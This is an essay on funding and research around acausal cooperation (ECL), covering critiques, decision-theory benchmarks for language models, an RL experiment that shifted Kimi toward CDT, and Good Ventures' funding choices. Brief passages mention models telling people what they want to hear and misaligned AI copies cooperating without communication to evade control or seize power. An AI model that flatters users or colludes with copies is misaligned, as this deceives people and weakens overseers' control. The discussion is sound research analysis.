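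Treutlein didn't intend the model for practical use, though he thinks it could support preliminary simulations of how valuable ECL might be. His open questions include which agents are similar enough to us and what they value. He also asks whether humans can make useful progress at all on working out how those values are distributed.

### Do correlated agents share our values?

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center, doubts that there is much to trade. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), he sketches a model in which agents' decisions correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He therefore thinks ECL may give no guidance to humans or early AI systems, and probably none to advanced superintelligences either.

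The Center's site dates this essay to 26 December 2025, but it is older. By April 2025 DiGiovanni had linked to it on LessWrong as something he wrote "a while back", adding that it basically held up but mattered less than other things readers could think about. Another critic of ECL, Jim Buhler, cites it as a text from 2023 that appeared in 2024. DiGiovanni posts his opinions as his own, so we can't infer from them why the Center changed its priorities.

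The objection depends on how strongly our choice correlates with the choices of agents that share our goals, compared with those that don't. Suppose a million agents share our goals and ten million don't. Each agent with our goals that compromises sets those goals back by 1 unit, and each other agent that compromises advances them by 5. If our compromising makes every agent one percentage point more likely to compromise, we gain 500,000 units and lose 10,000. But if it makes agents with our goals 50 percentage points more likely to compromise, and the others still only one, the loss rises to 500,000 and cancels the gain.

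Buhler, who had studied the conditions for correlated decisions during a research fellowship, made a similar argument in June 2023. He accepts that people should in theory follow ECL, but disputes that they should change which causes they support. To do that, an altruist would need to know what the agents whose decisions correlate with hers value, in what proportions, and which actions would help them.

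According to Buhler, two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process evidence in much the same way, and have seen similar evidence. Even the same person at two different times rarely meets these conditions. Alice might accept an argument on Monday and reject it on Thursday because her mood has changed or a different person explained it. Buhler compares correlated minds to animals that look and behave alike. These usually have a common ancestor, and unrelated species rarely evolve the same form. An agent that decides as Alice does has therefore probably developed as she did and acquired similar values.

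Some correlated agents might have other values, but they would have reached Alice's way of deciding by an unusual route. Buhler sees no reason to expect their values to be typical of agents who follow ECL. If Alice guesses their values, she is more likely to waste her effort than to benefit from a trade, so she should act as she would have without ECL.

Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, which makes his conditions look more demanding than they are. ECL needs only small changes in probability, and Alice's correlation with a stranger who shares some of her reasoning might be enough. But this answers only half of his case, because weak correlations with strangers are of little use to her if her correlations with people who share her values are vastly stronger. Buhler has since said that he disagrees with parts of the piece or thinks they need more justification, and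 that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

Finnveden replies more directly that the argument for ECL is nearly the same for someone who mainly wants to create happiness as for someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, and he knows of people in both groups who have thought about it in similar ways. He therefore questions why one person's response should be much weaker evidence about the other group than about their own. He grants that the agents most like us in other respects may also be the ones who share our values. On balance, he guesses that his decisions provide at least a tenth as much evidence about people with other values as about people with his own. In the example above, a tenfold gap would leave a gain of 500,000 against a loss of 100,000. However, he expects weaker correlations with aliens, and weaker still with AI systems.

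Defenders of ECL can also argue for it without naming anyone's values. An agent with almost any goals can consider a general policy of benefiting everyone who reasons this way. One such policy is to build AI systems that cooperate with agents whose goals differ from their own, which would help many kinds of agent. This is a good answer to Buhler's demand for detailed knowledge. But the Center and others already supported building such systems for ordinary reasons, so accepting ECL would mostly strengthen their support somewhat.

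### Correlations that nobody can check

Martín Soto, who has written on acausal trade between AI systems, questions whether there is a correct correlation to discover. He imagines two systems, Alice and Bob, that can read each other's code but cannot fully work out what it will do. Each relies on rules of thumb that have helped it predict other programs. Alice considers a commitment in the hope that Bob will cooperate, but her rules suggest that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob's rules suggest that he would have cooperated, but because Alice never commits, neither learns who was right.

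A system can't test its beliefs about what would have followed from a choice that nobody made, whereas a calculation will eventually contradict its false beliefs about ordinary mathematics. Two systems could agree about every fact they can check and still disagree about how strongly their decisions correlate. Occasionally acting at random would give them some evidence, but it could also disrupt cooperation that already works.

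Soto doesn't think this ruins acausal trade. He expects capable systems to settle on similar rules of thumb because some work better than others. He puts the chance that superintelligent systems fail to coordinate for this reason at about 20%, assuming coordination is their only aim. Humans are in a worse position because they can't read a distant agent's code or even their own. If one researcher expects strong correlations with aliens and another expects none, they have no experiment that would settle the disagreement.

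Researchers could test part of this question by presenting the argument for ECL to people with very different values and seeing whether the same considerations persuade them. If people's responses depended heavily on their values, that would support DiGiovanni, at least for humans.

### Three complaints

People who say that ECL gives no guidance may mean that research on it cannot make progress, that progress would not change anyone's actions, or that nobody can tell whether those changes would do good or harm. These complaints call for different responses from a funder.

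The record shows that some progress is possible. Treutlein proved several results about when compromises are stable, and Finnveden turned a vague idea into a list that others could criticise. Progress on what distant agents value has been much slower, and if Soto is right, some questions about correlation may have no answer. Thomas Larsen funded the 2025 project even though he feared it would achieve nothing, and funders have paid for early work in other fields without a settled theory. A sensible response would be to fund a few limited projects, such as the simulations Treutlein suggests, and to stop if the range of plausible answers doesn't narrow.

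The complaint that progress wouldn't change anyone's actions is stronger. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million a year, and research on ECL has a 1% chance of showing that $10 million of this should go to something 20% better. The research is then worth 0.01 × $10 million × 0.2 = $20,000 for each year the finding would apply. If the better option were five times as good, as in Finnveden's example about suffering, the research would be worth $400,000. Most of his other estimates are closer to the smaller figure. On these invented numbers, a foundation should fund one or two researchers but has no reason to build a large programme.

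There is also some evidence that this doubt influenced researchers, but none that it influenced funders. Buhler gave it as one of his main reasons for thinking that research on ECL is not a priority, and DiGiovanni has turned to problems he considers more important. When researchers leave a subject, donors have fewer people to fund. It is also fair to expect the research to guide action, because funders routinely ask what a study on any subject would change.

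There are specific reasons to be unsure whether ECL does good or harm. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents who ignore ECL score 5, 5 and 15. A compromise among all three would give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two can do better by cooperating only with each other, which gives them 8 each and leaves the third with 5. If we are in the third agent's position, spreading ECL could make us worse off. Forethought adds that groups united by shared values might fund bad things, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, and that coordination could make them easier to threaten with something they all hate. It thinks most groups would still benefit, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering might not.

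Even research could do harm, because finding out what distant agents do could remove an EDT follower's reason to cooperate. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a post answering common objections, tentatively contrasts this with ordinary acausal trade, where knowing more about a partner helps. The danger seems remote while nobody can observe distant agents. Larsen also wasn't sure that success would do more good than harm, so he chose researchers he trusted. Not knowing whether ECL helps is a reason to investigate before promoting it, but a poor reason to do nothing, because the uncertainty will remain until somebody studies it.

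### The same doubt about other AI work

Much other work on the long-term effects of AI faces the same uncertainty. For example, a technique that makes AI systems safer may also make them more useful and speed up their development, and a law that slows careful companies may help careless ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) acknowledges that its current projects might make things worse, and it responded by seeking money to hire a researcher for its work on identifying when they would.

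Some philosophers think this uncertainty is more than a lack of data. Suppose a grant would do 10 units of good if it works and 10 units of harm if it backfires, and the evidence only shows that the chance of success is somewhere between 40% and 60%. The expected value is then anywhere from −2 to +2. One common rule excludes an option only if another is better across the whole range, so the donor may make the grant or refuse it. DiGiovanni, who doubts that people should always reduce their uncertainty to a single number, has discussed the objection that this rule would permit almost anything. He accepts that it would if people judged acts only by their total consequences. Buhler's views moved in a similar direction. He now finds it amusing that in 2023 he rejected ECL but still favoured other speculative causes based on seemingly arbitrary best guesses.

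A donor could still reasonably prefer ordinary AI safety, which Andrew Critch thinks should keep its priority regardless of one's view of acausal trade. Researchers can test whether a method stops a model from deceiving its users, but a donor could not check whether a distant civilisation had returned her favour. Research on how to govern space or divide up distant galaxies is also hard to check, since nobody will know for a very long time whether it did any good. Donors have nevertheless given Forethought, which studies such questions, several times as much as they have openly given to acausal research.

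## The proposal to shape how AI systems reason about decisions, and the case for leaving it to later AI

If nobody today can tell which distant agents' decisions correlate with ours, perhaps people should leave the question to future AI systems. Chi Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper hope to use AI assistants for much of their own acausal research. But in their 2025 appeal they argued that one part of the problem cannot wait, because by then those systems may have settled on a poor way of answering the question.

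### Why waiting looks sensible

Compromise with distant civilisations can wait beyond this decade, because humanity has little to offer them yet and most of the gains from ECL would come in a far future where people or AI systems control much greater resources. A twenty-year delay would lose a tiny fraction of gains spread over millions of years. An AI system that reasons much better than philosophers might also make more progress on Newcomb's problem in a month than they have since 1969.

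AI safety work also keeps the option open, because if people stay in control of advanced AI, they can return to acausal questions later with its help. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, who shared the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views on almost everything else, put the chance above 99% that a superintelligent AI with the right goals would secure humanity's future even if it followed causal decision theory (CDT). Even supporters of ECL recommend leaving details such as which agents to help, and how much, for later.

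Suppose a piece of research costs $1 million today, and AI assistants could do it for $10,000 in ten years. If nobody needs the answer sooner, a donor who waits can spend the other $990,000 on making AI safe.

This reasoning holds only if the answer arrives before anyone makes the decision that depends on it, the decision is still open, and the later people or systems judge the question fairly. Most acausal research probably meets the first two conditions, so the disagreement is mainly about the last.

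### Why a follower of CDT would build more of the same

Suppose an AI system that follows CDT spends Monday designing a successor that will take over on Tuesday. It aims for the design with the best physical effects, and it expects the successor to face Newcomb's problem.

If the predictor will examine the successor on Wednesday, the successor's design affects her prediction. The system therefore builds a successor that takes one box in such cases, because it will earn far more on average. But if the predictor filled the boxes on Sunday, nothing the system does on Monday can change their contents. The system then builds a successor that takes both boxes, because it will earn $1,000 more.

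Decision theorists call the result son-of-CDT. It cooperates where its design can influence what others do, and otherwise acts as CDT recommends. Its design can't influence civilisations beyond the reach of any signal, so it never takes part in ECL. When this successor designs a system of its own, Sunday is still in the past and those civilisations are still out of reach, so it has no reason to change the rule.

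Greater intelligence might not help, because a smarter system would predict each design's effects more accurately but still judge the design by those effects. It could also dismiss the greater wealth of agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem, as defenders of CDT already do. Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper point out in their Manifund appeal that other decision theories are self-reinforcing in the same way. Whichever theory is established first therefore has an advantage unrelated to its merits.

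The argument assumes that a system uses its current decision theory to choose its next one. People don't usually change their views this way. A philosopher who changes her mind about Newcomb's problem does so because she finds an argument persuasive, not because she has calculated that the change will benefit her. An AI system that treats decision theory as an open question might do the same. The argument therefore shows only that greater intelligence could leave CDT in place.

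### How training and advice could spread one view

AI companies might teach their systems CDT without intending to, because it is a leading theory among academics and ordinary game theory assumes it. The appeal also identifies a more specific cause in companies' use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Most such training with several agents produces behaviour that fits CDT.

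In 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested whether this behaviour would spread to a model's opinions. Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Cooperating lowered a player's own score by one point and raised the other player's by two, so each gained one point if both cooperated and none if both defected.

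The training compared each of Kimi's answers with other answers to the same problem. Suppose Kimi cooperates 90% of the time. An answer that cooperates earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average, and one that defects earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The average over all answers is 0.9, so the training encourages defection. Repeating this eventually leaves every copy defecting and scoring nothing, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

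None of the training problems mentioned decision theory, but after training Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) when asked which decision theory is correct. On a separate set of 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory (EDT) to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way.

The experiment shows only that such an effect is possible. The researchers chose a very simple game to make the effect easy to find, and they doubt that companies train on anything so similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Companies could also reward a team of copies for its joint score, which in this game is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. That would encourage cooperation and might push a model's opinions away from CDT.

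One reader of the results expected companies to do this anyway, because they have strong commercial reasons to want their systems to work well together. Another replied that son-of-CDT would be enough for that, since a company loses money if its agents sabotage one another, but not if they ignore a civilisation that has no contact with its customers.

Some safety researchers might prefer CDT because misaligned copies that cooperate without communicating could be harder to control, and copies that follow CDT might find some ways of seizing power harder. Under the appeal, a company could still train particular systems towards CDT for this reason, but it should take care that the training doesn't settle the matter for every later system.

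AI systems could also spread a view of decision theory through the advice they give. Most people know little about the subject, so their opinions are easy to change, and a language model is far easier to consult than a philosopher. If the first widely used systems favour CDT, they may persuade the people who train and instruct the next ones. This could happen without anyone using the term "decision theory", for example if an assistant advised thousands of managers to ignore what their choices imply about the choices of similar people.

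Models from several rival companies could still give conflicting advice, which would make it harder for one view to dominate. There is no direct evidence yet that AI systems have changed many people's minds about decision theory.

### What tests of language models have found

Oesterheld and colleagues published the first large set of test questions on the subject in December 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the current version, DTBench, as 537 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands the situation. Random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no agreed answers.

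According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, the 2024 study found that models were more likely to take one box if they did better on the questions with correct answers, and also if they scored well on general tests of ability. The post itself found that the main models of early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion problem. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends this combination, but so do careful defenders of EDT.

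The trend seems to have continued. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. In the Kimi study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 attempts.

These results support the case for waiting. According to the 2025 appeal, AI systems were bad at reasoning about decision theory and likely to stay relatively bad at it. But by August 2026, Fable 5 was answering 98% of the 407 questions correctly. Stronger models have also been moving away from CDT.

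A less comforting explanation, from one of DTBench's developers, is that companies have not yet done much of the training that would favour CDT. If so, the trend could reverse as they train more systems to work alongside one another. The Kimi experiment supports this, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of their training resembles the experiment's.

Some of the attitude questions are also poor measures. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model, gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a programmer's training method will make her system behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as agreement with CDT. But someone could reject CDT and still think the assistant has no duty to mention it. Including such questions makes a model look less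 favourable to EDT than it is.

### Do a model's opinions predict its choices?

A model that praises cooperation in a philosophical discussion might still defect when it has something to lose. Kundu and colleagues tested choices directly by telling nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and recording ten decisions at each level.

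Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even when told the other player was 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven out of ten decisions, and never cooperated when similarity was higher. The older GPT-4o chose almost at random at every level.

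The models' written reasoning was mostly self-interested, and it relied more on arguments like Hofstadter's as similarity rose. But the models did not treat the scores as a careful decision theorist would. Three of them sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed and was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. Cooperation also fell when there were several other players, which matters for ECL because ECL involves a vast number of agents.

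*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. This suggests that they respond to the correlation and not to a sense of kinship. Forecasts based on a model's behaviour in five to ten earlier situations accounted, on average, for about half of the variation in its choices in new situations.

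A willingness to cooperate can be dangerous if a model misjudges the other player. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studied prediction between agents that influence one another without communicating. In a comment on related work, Chan warned that a model that expects others to reason as it does may lose out to models that don't, and saw some evidence that GPT-5 had this weakness. Kundu and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that read one another's reasoning. The models consistently judged themselves to be highly similar to each other.

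Training Kimi to defect changed what it said about decision theory, so there is some connection between choices and opinions. But its opinions depended heavily on the wording of the question. After training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin was irrational, compared with none before. Yet it never said that LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperation, recommended irrational behaviour in the same problem. A reader of the study suspected that models also tell people what they want to hear, because someone who asks about FDT probably supports it.

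A model's choice doesn't reveal which decision theory it follows either. Suppose a follower of EDT plays Kimi's game against a copy, and at first considers every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect the copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, and its average score is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If it defects, it should expect the copy to cooperate with probability 1/3, and its average score is 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. So it should defect, just as a follower of CDT would.

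A model's answer to Newcomb's problem is weak evidence of how it would treat another agent when real resources were at stake. Researchers therefore have to test both opinions and choices, preferably during ordinary tasks that don't raise philosophical questions.

### Wei Dai's objection

Nguyen had argued before the 2025 appeal that people may have only a temporary chance to make AI systems adopt ECL. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could use the chance well. The obvious method is to give AI systems a decision theory that recommends ECL, but he thought too many problems remained open for researchers to finish such a theory in time. He would not want an AI system to make enormous decisions using a theory that people had specified badly. He proposed making AI systems competent at philosophy and letting them solve decision theory before acting on it.

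Nguyen agreed with much of this. She said she had not committed fully to the subject partly because the available methods did not excite her. She also blamed her limited technical knowledge, and pointed out that nobody had good ideas for AI safety when that field began.

Dai's objection is strong against building any particular decision theory into AI, including FDT, which is still incomplete. It is weaker against the 2025 appeal, which aimed mainly to remove accidental biases towards CDT and improve models' reasoning. For example, a company can stop rewarding copies of a model for exploiting one another without knowing which decision theory is right.

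But the two goals are hard to separate in practice. The team planned to add examples of good decision-theoretic reasoning to the text that models learn from, and someone has to decide which examples are good. A defender of CDT could fairly suspect that the team would mistake its own opinions for good reasoning. According to the appeal, the team worries more about CDT than about other theories, though it wants civilisation to choose among them carefully.

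### The turn to conceptual reasoning

The team's later work is close to what Dai recommended. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies train their models mostly on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so the models tend to be worse at questions that people can settle only by argument. These include many questions about managing advanced AI, such as how to avoid disastrous failures of cooperation.

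Their index, made in collaboration with Anthropic, combines three tests. The largest counts for 60% and contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model rates the arguments and is scored on how closely its ratings match those of human experts. The second test counts for 20% and checks whether a model contradicts itself. For example, a model should never rate the claim "A and B" as more likely than the claim "A". The third test counts for the other 20% and consists of the DTBench questions that have correct answers.

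Because experts disagree, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85 on the argument test. With perfect scores on the other two tests, its total would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the team loosely expected scores on the argument test to approach their ceiling in about a year.

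The project also relies on AI. Models wrote almost 14,000 candidate questions for the consistency test, and the team checked and approved 567 of them for the index. The team can also ask one model to write a new argument and another to rate it, using human ratings of other arguments as examples. If this works well, AI systems could produce and check far more philosophy than three people could read.

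It could also spread one view of philosophy. Cooper rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments herself. Between four and six people rated a sample of about 50 and then discussed it for seven or eight hours, and the experts agreed with each other more closely than models agreed with them. But experts who work together may share blind spots, and these raters include the inventor of ECL. If companies trained models to match the ratings, the models would learn the raters' mistakes along with their skill. Critics of ECL and defenders of CDT could reduce this risk by rating the same arguments independently.

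### What can wait and what cannot

Research on acausal interactions can mostly wait. The questions of how strongly distant agents' decisions correlate and what a fair compromise would look like will be the same in twenty years, and better AI systems may answer them faster. Work to keep AI systems from settling on one decision theory may not be able to wait, because companies are training these systems now. Leaving the other questions to later AI also requires work to keep that AI from being biased about them.

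Even research can go wrong if later AI systems do it carelessly, because learning certain facts before making a deal can ruin it. Suppose two farmers each have a 50% chance of losing their harvest. Both are more secure if they agree in advance to share whatever survives. But if one farmer can secretly check her field first, she will want to share only when her own harvest has failed, and a partner who knows this will refuse to share with her at all. An AI system that studied distant agents before deciding how to treat them might lose opportunities in the same way. Before such a system starts its research, somebody may need to think about what it should avoid learning.

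The donor who could save $990,000 by waiting can weigh this risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI systems will settle on a bad decision theory before the cheap research becomes available, and that spending the money now has a 10% chance of preventing it. Her money then has a 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% chance of making the difference, so acting now is worthwhile if a bad outcome would cost more than $990,000 ÷ 0.005 = $198 million. The loss described in the appeal is far larger, so the exact amount matters less than the probabilities, which nobody knows. She would also have to compare the result with what the same money could achieve in AI safety.

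Faster AI progress makes human research on acausal questions less valuable. If capable assistants arrive in three years instead of ten, a finding made today comes only three years before they could make it. But faster progress also leaves less time to influence the systems that will do this research and advise people about it. That work becomes more urgent but also more likely to come too late, as Dai feared. The order in which abilities improve also matters, because if models become very persuasive before they reason well about philosophy, early mistakes could spread widely before better systems can correct them.

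By the three-question test, deferral has influenced at least some researchers. Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper moved much of their effort from acausal research to AI tools that might do that research. However, no funder has publicly given deferral as a reason for refusing to fund acausal work. Deferral also cannot explain much of the neglect before about 2023, when few people expected AI systems to do serious philosophy soon.

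Donors have not applied this argument consistently. Later AI systems might also be better at working out how to govern space or protect digital minds, yet Forethought raised money to study both now. Early decisions on these subjects could be hard to reverse, and the team makes the same claim about decision theory. A funder could reasonably reply that the claim rests on a theoretical argument and one small experiment, while the strongest models are moving in the opposite direction.

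That reply supports a small programme of tests. In a proposal from the researchers who trained Kimi, one group would try to make realistic training push a model towards CDT, and another would try to prevent it. AI companies could also report how each new model's attitudes and choices changed during training. There would be much less reason to hurry if realistic training had no effect, but if the effect were large, companies would have to act before they handed these questions to their models.

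## Good Ventures' withdrawal from unusual causes and the cost to reputation

A donor may think acausal research is worthwhile and still not want to be known for funding it. Because the work is hard to explain and easy to mock, a foundation that funds it may have to defend it in public. Good Ventures stopped funding several unusual subjects in June 2024, partly because of concerns like these. Dustin Moskovitz discussed the decision at length online. Oliver Habryka, a critic, gave a harsher account in the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025).

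### The June 2024 announcement

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", specialised subjects within its main programmes. They made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one programme. By default, it also no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term. It said rapid growth had "stretched us too thin", because each new subject took a lot of its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to concentrate on work its leaders believed in more, and said the decision did not reflect the value of the work it was leaving.

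The announcement did not list the subjects, but Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, named one when he shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*. His staff had hoped to explore research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. He invited other interested donors to get in touch. Readers of the post reported that Good Ventures was also leaving the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had made the decision itself rather than leaving Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits.

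No public statement by Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy mentions acausal research. The claim that Good Ventures would not fund it rests on Thomas Larsen's remark on Manifund. The remark is plausible, because the foundation was avoiding new causes and acausal research would have been one, but it is not evidence that the foundation refused a grant.

### Moskovitz's explanation

Moskovitz answered questions under Berger's post. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, had guessed at two reasons for the decision. One was that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did not think the work was valuable, and "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying so. The other was that they wanted to avoid work that might hurt their reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them other problems.

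Moskovitz rejected the first guess, saying he generally believed the subjects were all valuable in expectation. He called the second "basically right", but thought the harm extended to the effective altruism movement. For example, he thought research on digital minds might lead people to think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

Many readers took this to mean the decision was about public relations. Moskovitz objected that he had meant to endorse the whole guess, including the part about other drawbacks, and withdrew his endorsement. In several comments, which a reader later collected in the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he calls "PR risk" too narrow a description and lists energy, attention, stress and political influence as tighter limits for him than money.

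He gave two examples of burdens other than money. His political work made him anxious about retaliation, which he accepted because he believed in the work. He was less convinced that money should go to insects when it could help chickens, cows or pigs, even after thinking about it for a long time. The sums were small, but the number of such subjects kept growing. Good Ventures had therefore stopped funding subjects where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high.

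Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money later supported. He had once suggested giving a large sum to an independent body that would choose its own grants, but his team persuaded him that critics would still blame him for its choices. Many people in San Francisco already resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for Boudin. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. A public clarification did little to change people's minds.

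If a foundation's leaders are limited more by time than by money, small and strange subjects are a poor use of their time. Suppose they need 50 hours a year to understand any subject well enough to defend funding it. An AI safety programme that spends $50 million a year takes an hour of their time for every $1 million, while an acausal programme that spends $500,000 a year takes an hour for every $10,000. Each dollar of acausal research would have to do 100 times as much good to be an equally good use of their time.

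Habryka replied that Moskovitz could give the money without defending every grant. The public tolerates billionaires who buy yachts without explaining themselves, so it might tolerate unexplained donations too. This would reduce the hours in the example to almost nothing. But Moskovitz felt responsible for his grantees' opinions, while a yacht's owner doesn't feel responsible for its builders' opinions. He said he no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He knew he might be passing up valuable work, but preferred that to continuing as before.

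### Habryka's account and Open Philanthropy's replies

In the podcast, released in April 2025, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. After that, even a good project with little risk to anyone's reputation could be funded only if the low risk was obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

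The hosts called the episode one-sided and said that Habryka was unhappy about this too. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Habryka also had a personal stake. He had said that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had cut off Lightcone's funding, according to a comment under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum post about the decision's effects.

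The reader who collected Moskovitz's comments argued that Habryka's summary lost important details and made Moskovitz look worse than he deserved. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had been frustrated by particular misreadings but had confirmed the broad outline. Another reader suggested that the two accounts were nearly the same, since a bad reputation uses up a donor's attention and political influence. That is true of the Boudin affair, but doubts about whether insects deserve money more than chickens have little to do with reputation. Habryka's account therefore describes only part of the decision.

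His claim about exceptions matters most for acausal research. If staff could recommend only projects that were obviously safe, they might drop a strange proposal without showing it to Good Ventures, and there would be no refusal to find. This is harder to check because Moskovitz had stopped explaining particular decisions in detail, as he expected critics to use each new detail against him.

Open Philanthropy's staff accepted some of this criticism. Habryka predicted that the staff would be unable to make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, and called the change "huge". Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said that "huge" was a matter of judgment.

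Before the podcast, Habryka had complained that Open Philanthropy would fund nothing even slightly right of centre in politics. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, disputed this in *lukeprog's quick takes*, replying that Good Ventures had ruled out only some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said his team regularly recommended such work to other donors, and had more trouble finding promising projects than finding money for them.

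The two men also disagreed about how much those other donors mattered. Habryka thought Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, both overall and for his own team. Habryka then estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. He attributed about $10 million a year from other donors to Open Philanthropy's influence through one large joint project, and knew of no others as big. About three such projects would reduce Good Ventures' share to 95%. If Muehlhauser was right, a subject that Good Ventures refused to fund was more likely to get money elsewhere, provided Open Philanthropy's staff thought it worth recommending.

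### The reopening in October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as futurism and macrostrategy (the study of what will matter most for humanity's long-term future), case by case. Berger gave no reason for the change. He did not consider it huge, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors by then.

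Acausal research could count as macrostrategy, since it concerns what an advanced civilisation should do with its resources. No public statement settles whether Good Ventures sees it that way. Larsen's remark predates the reopening, so it doesn't cover the position since then.

The reopening showed that speculative research was not too embarrassing for Open Philanthropy to recommend. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it has evaluated Forethought and recommends it to donors in its network. Good Ventures does not necessarily fund Forethought, but an organisation that feared any association with strange ideas would be unlikely to let Forethought advertise its endorsement.

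### What digital minds had that acausal research lacked

Digital minds and acausal trade are both easy to mock, and both depend on unsettled philosophy. One difference is that digital minds had other wealthy backers. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, joined the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures in a consortium to support work on digital minds. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced fellowships for researchers and for people changing careers, as well as grants for applied projects. Macroscopic Ventures also gives to the Center on Long-Term Risk, so at least one of the three was familiar with acausal ideas.

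This fits what Moskovitz had asked for. In 2024 he said digital minds needed little money so far, and hoped for a funder who would also help with the intellectual work and the public explanations. By the time Good Ventures returned, three other funders were openly funding such work, so it no longer had to defend the subject alone. The subject had also become more respectable. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* notes that scientists increasingly called near-term AI sentience a real possibility, and that Anthropic devoted 22 of the 123 pages of its Claude 4 report to whether the model might matter morally. Nobody at Good Ventures has explained the change, so it is unclear whether either development was decisive.

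The review *Digital minds in 2025* also listed fellowships and events for people considering joining the field, including an Anthropic programme that planned to take some fellows to work on AI model welfare. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* ran until July 2026 and also covered the legal position of AI systems. According to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, Longview offered research fellowships to people with a doctorate or a law degree, and grants to anyone starting or expanding an organisation.

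Acausal research had nothing like this. The 2025 appeal raised money for one existing team, whose posts for newcomers were still drafts when the team reported to Manifund.

The team's request was also harder to understand. Anyone who has used a chatbot can see why somebody might ask whether it has feelings, and why it would matter if an AI system could suffer. On Manifund's *Acausal safety* page, the team argued that if humanity kept control of AI, handling acausal interactions well could multiply the value it creates. To see how better reasoning about decisions could lead to that benefit, a reader needs most of the argument for acausal cooperation.

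Digital minds also had advocates in the debate. Berger publicly singled out the subject as one his staff wanted to explore. Habryka told Moskovitz that a community that ignored the moral value of the minds it hoped to control had "pretty seriously lost its path". Habryka mentioned decision theory only in a list of neglected questions, and he thought that investigating these questions openly had attracted other wealthy donors. He did not claim that Good Ventures had withdrawn from decision theory.

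Acausal research had enough results to publish, but the team published its later work under the name "conceptual reasoning". A foundation could support that work without mentioning distant civilisations, which would harm its reputation less but would not make acausal research more respectable.

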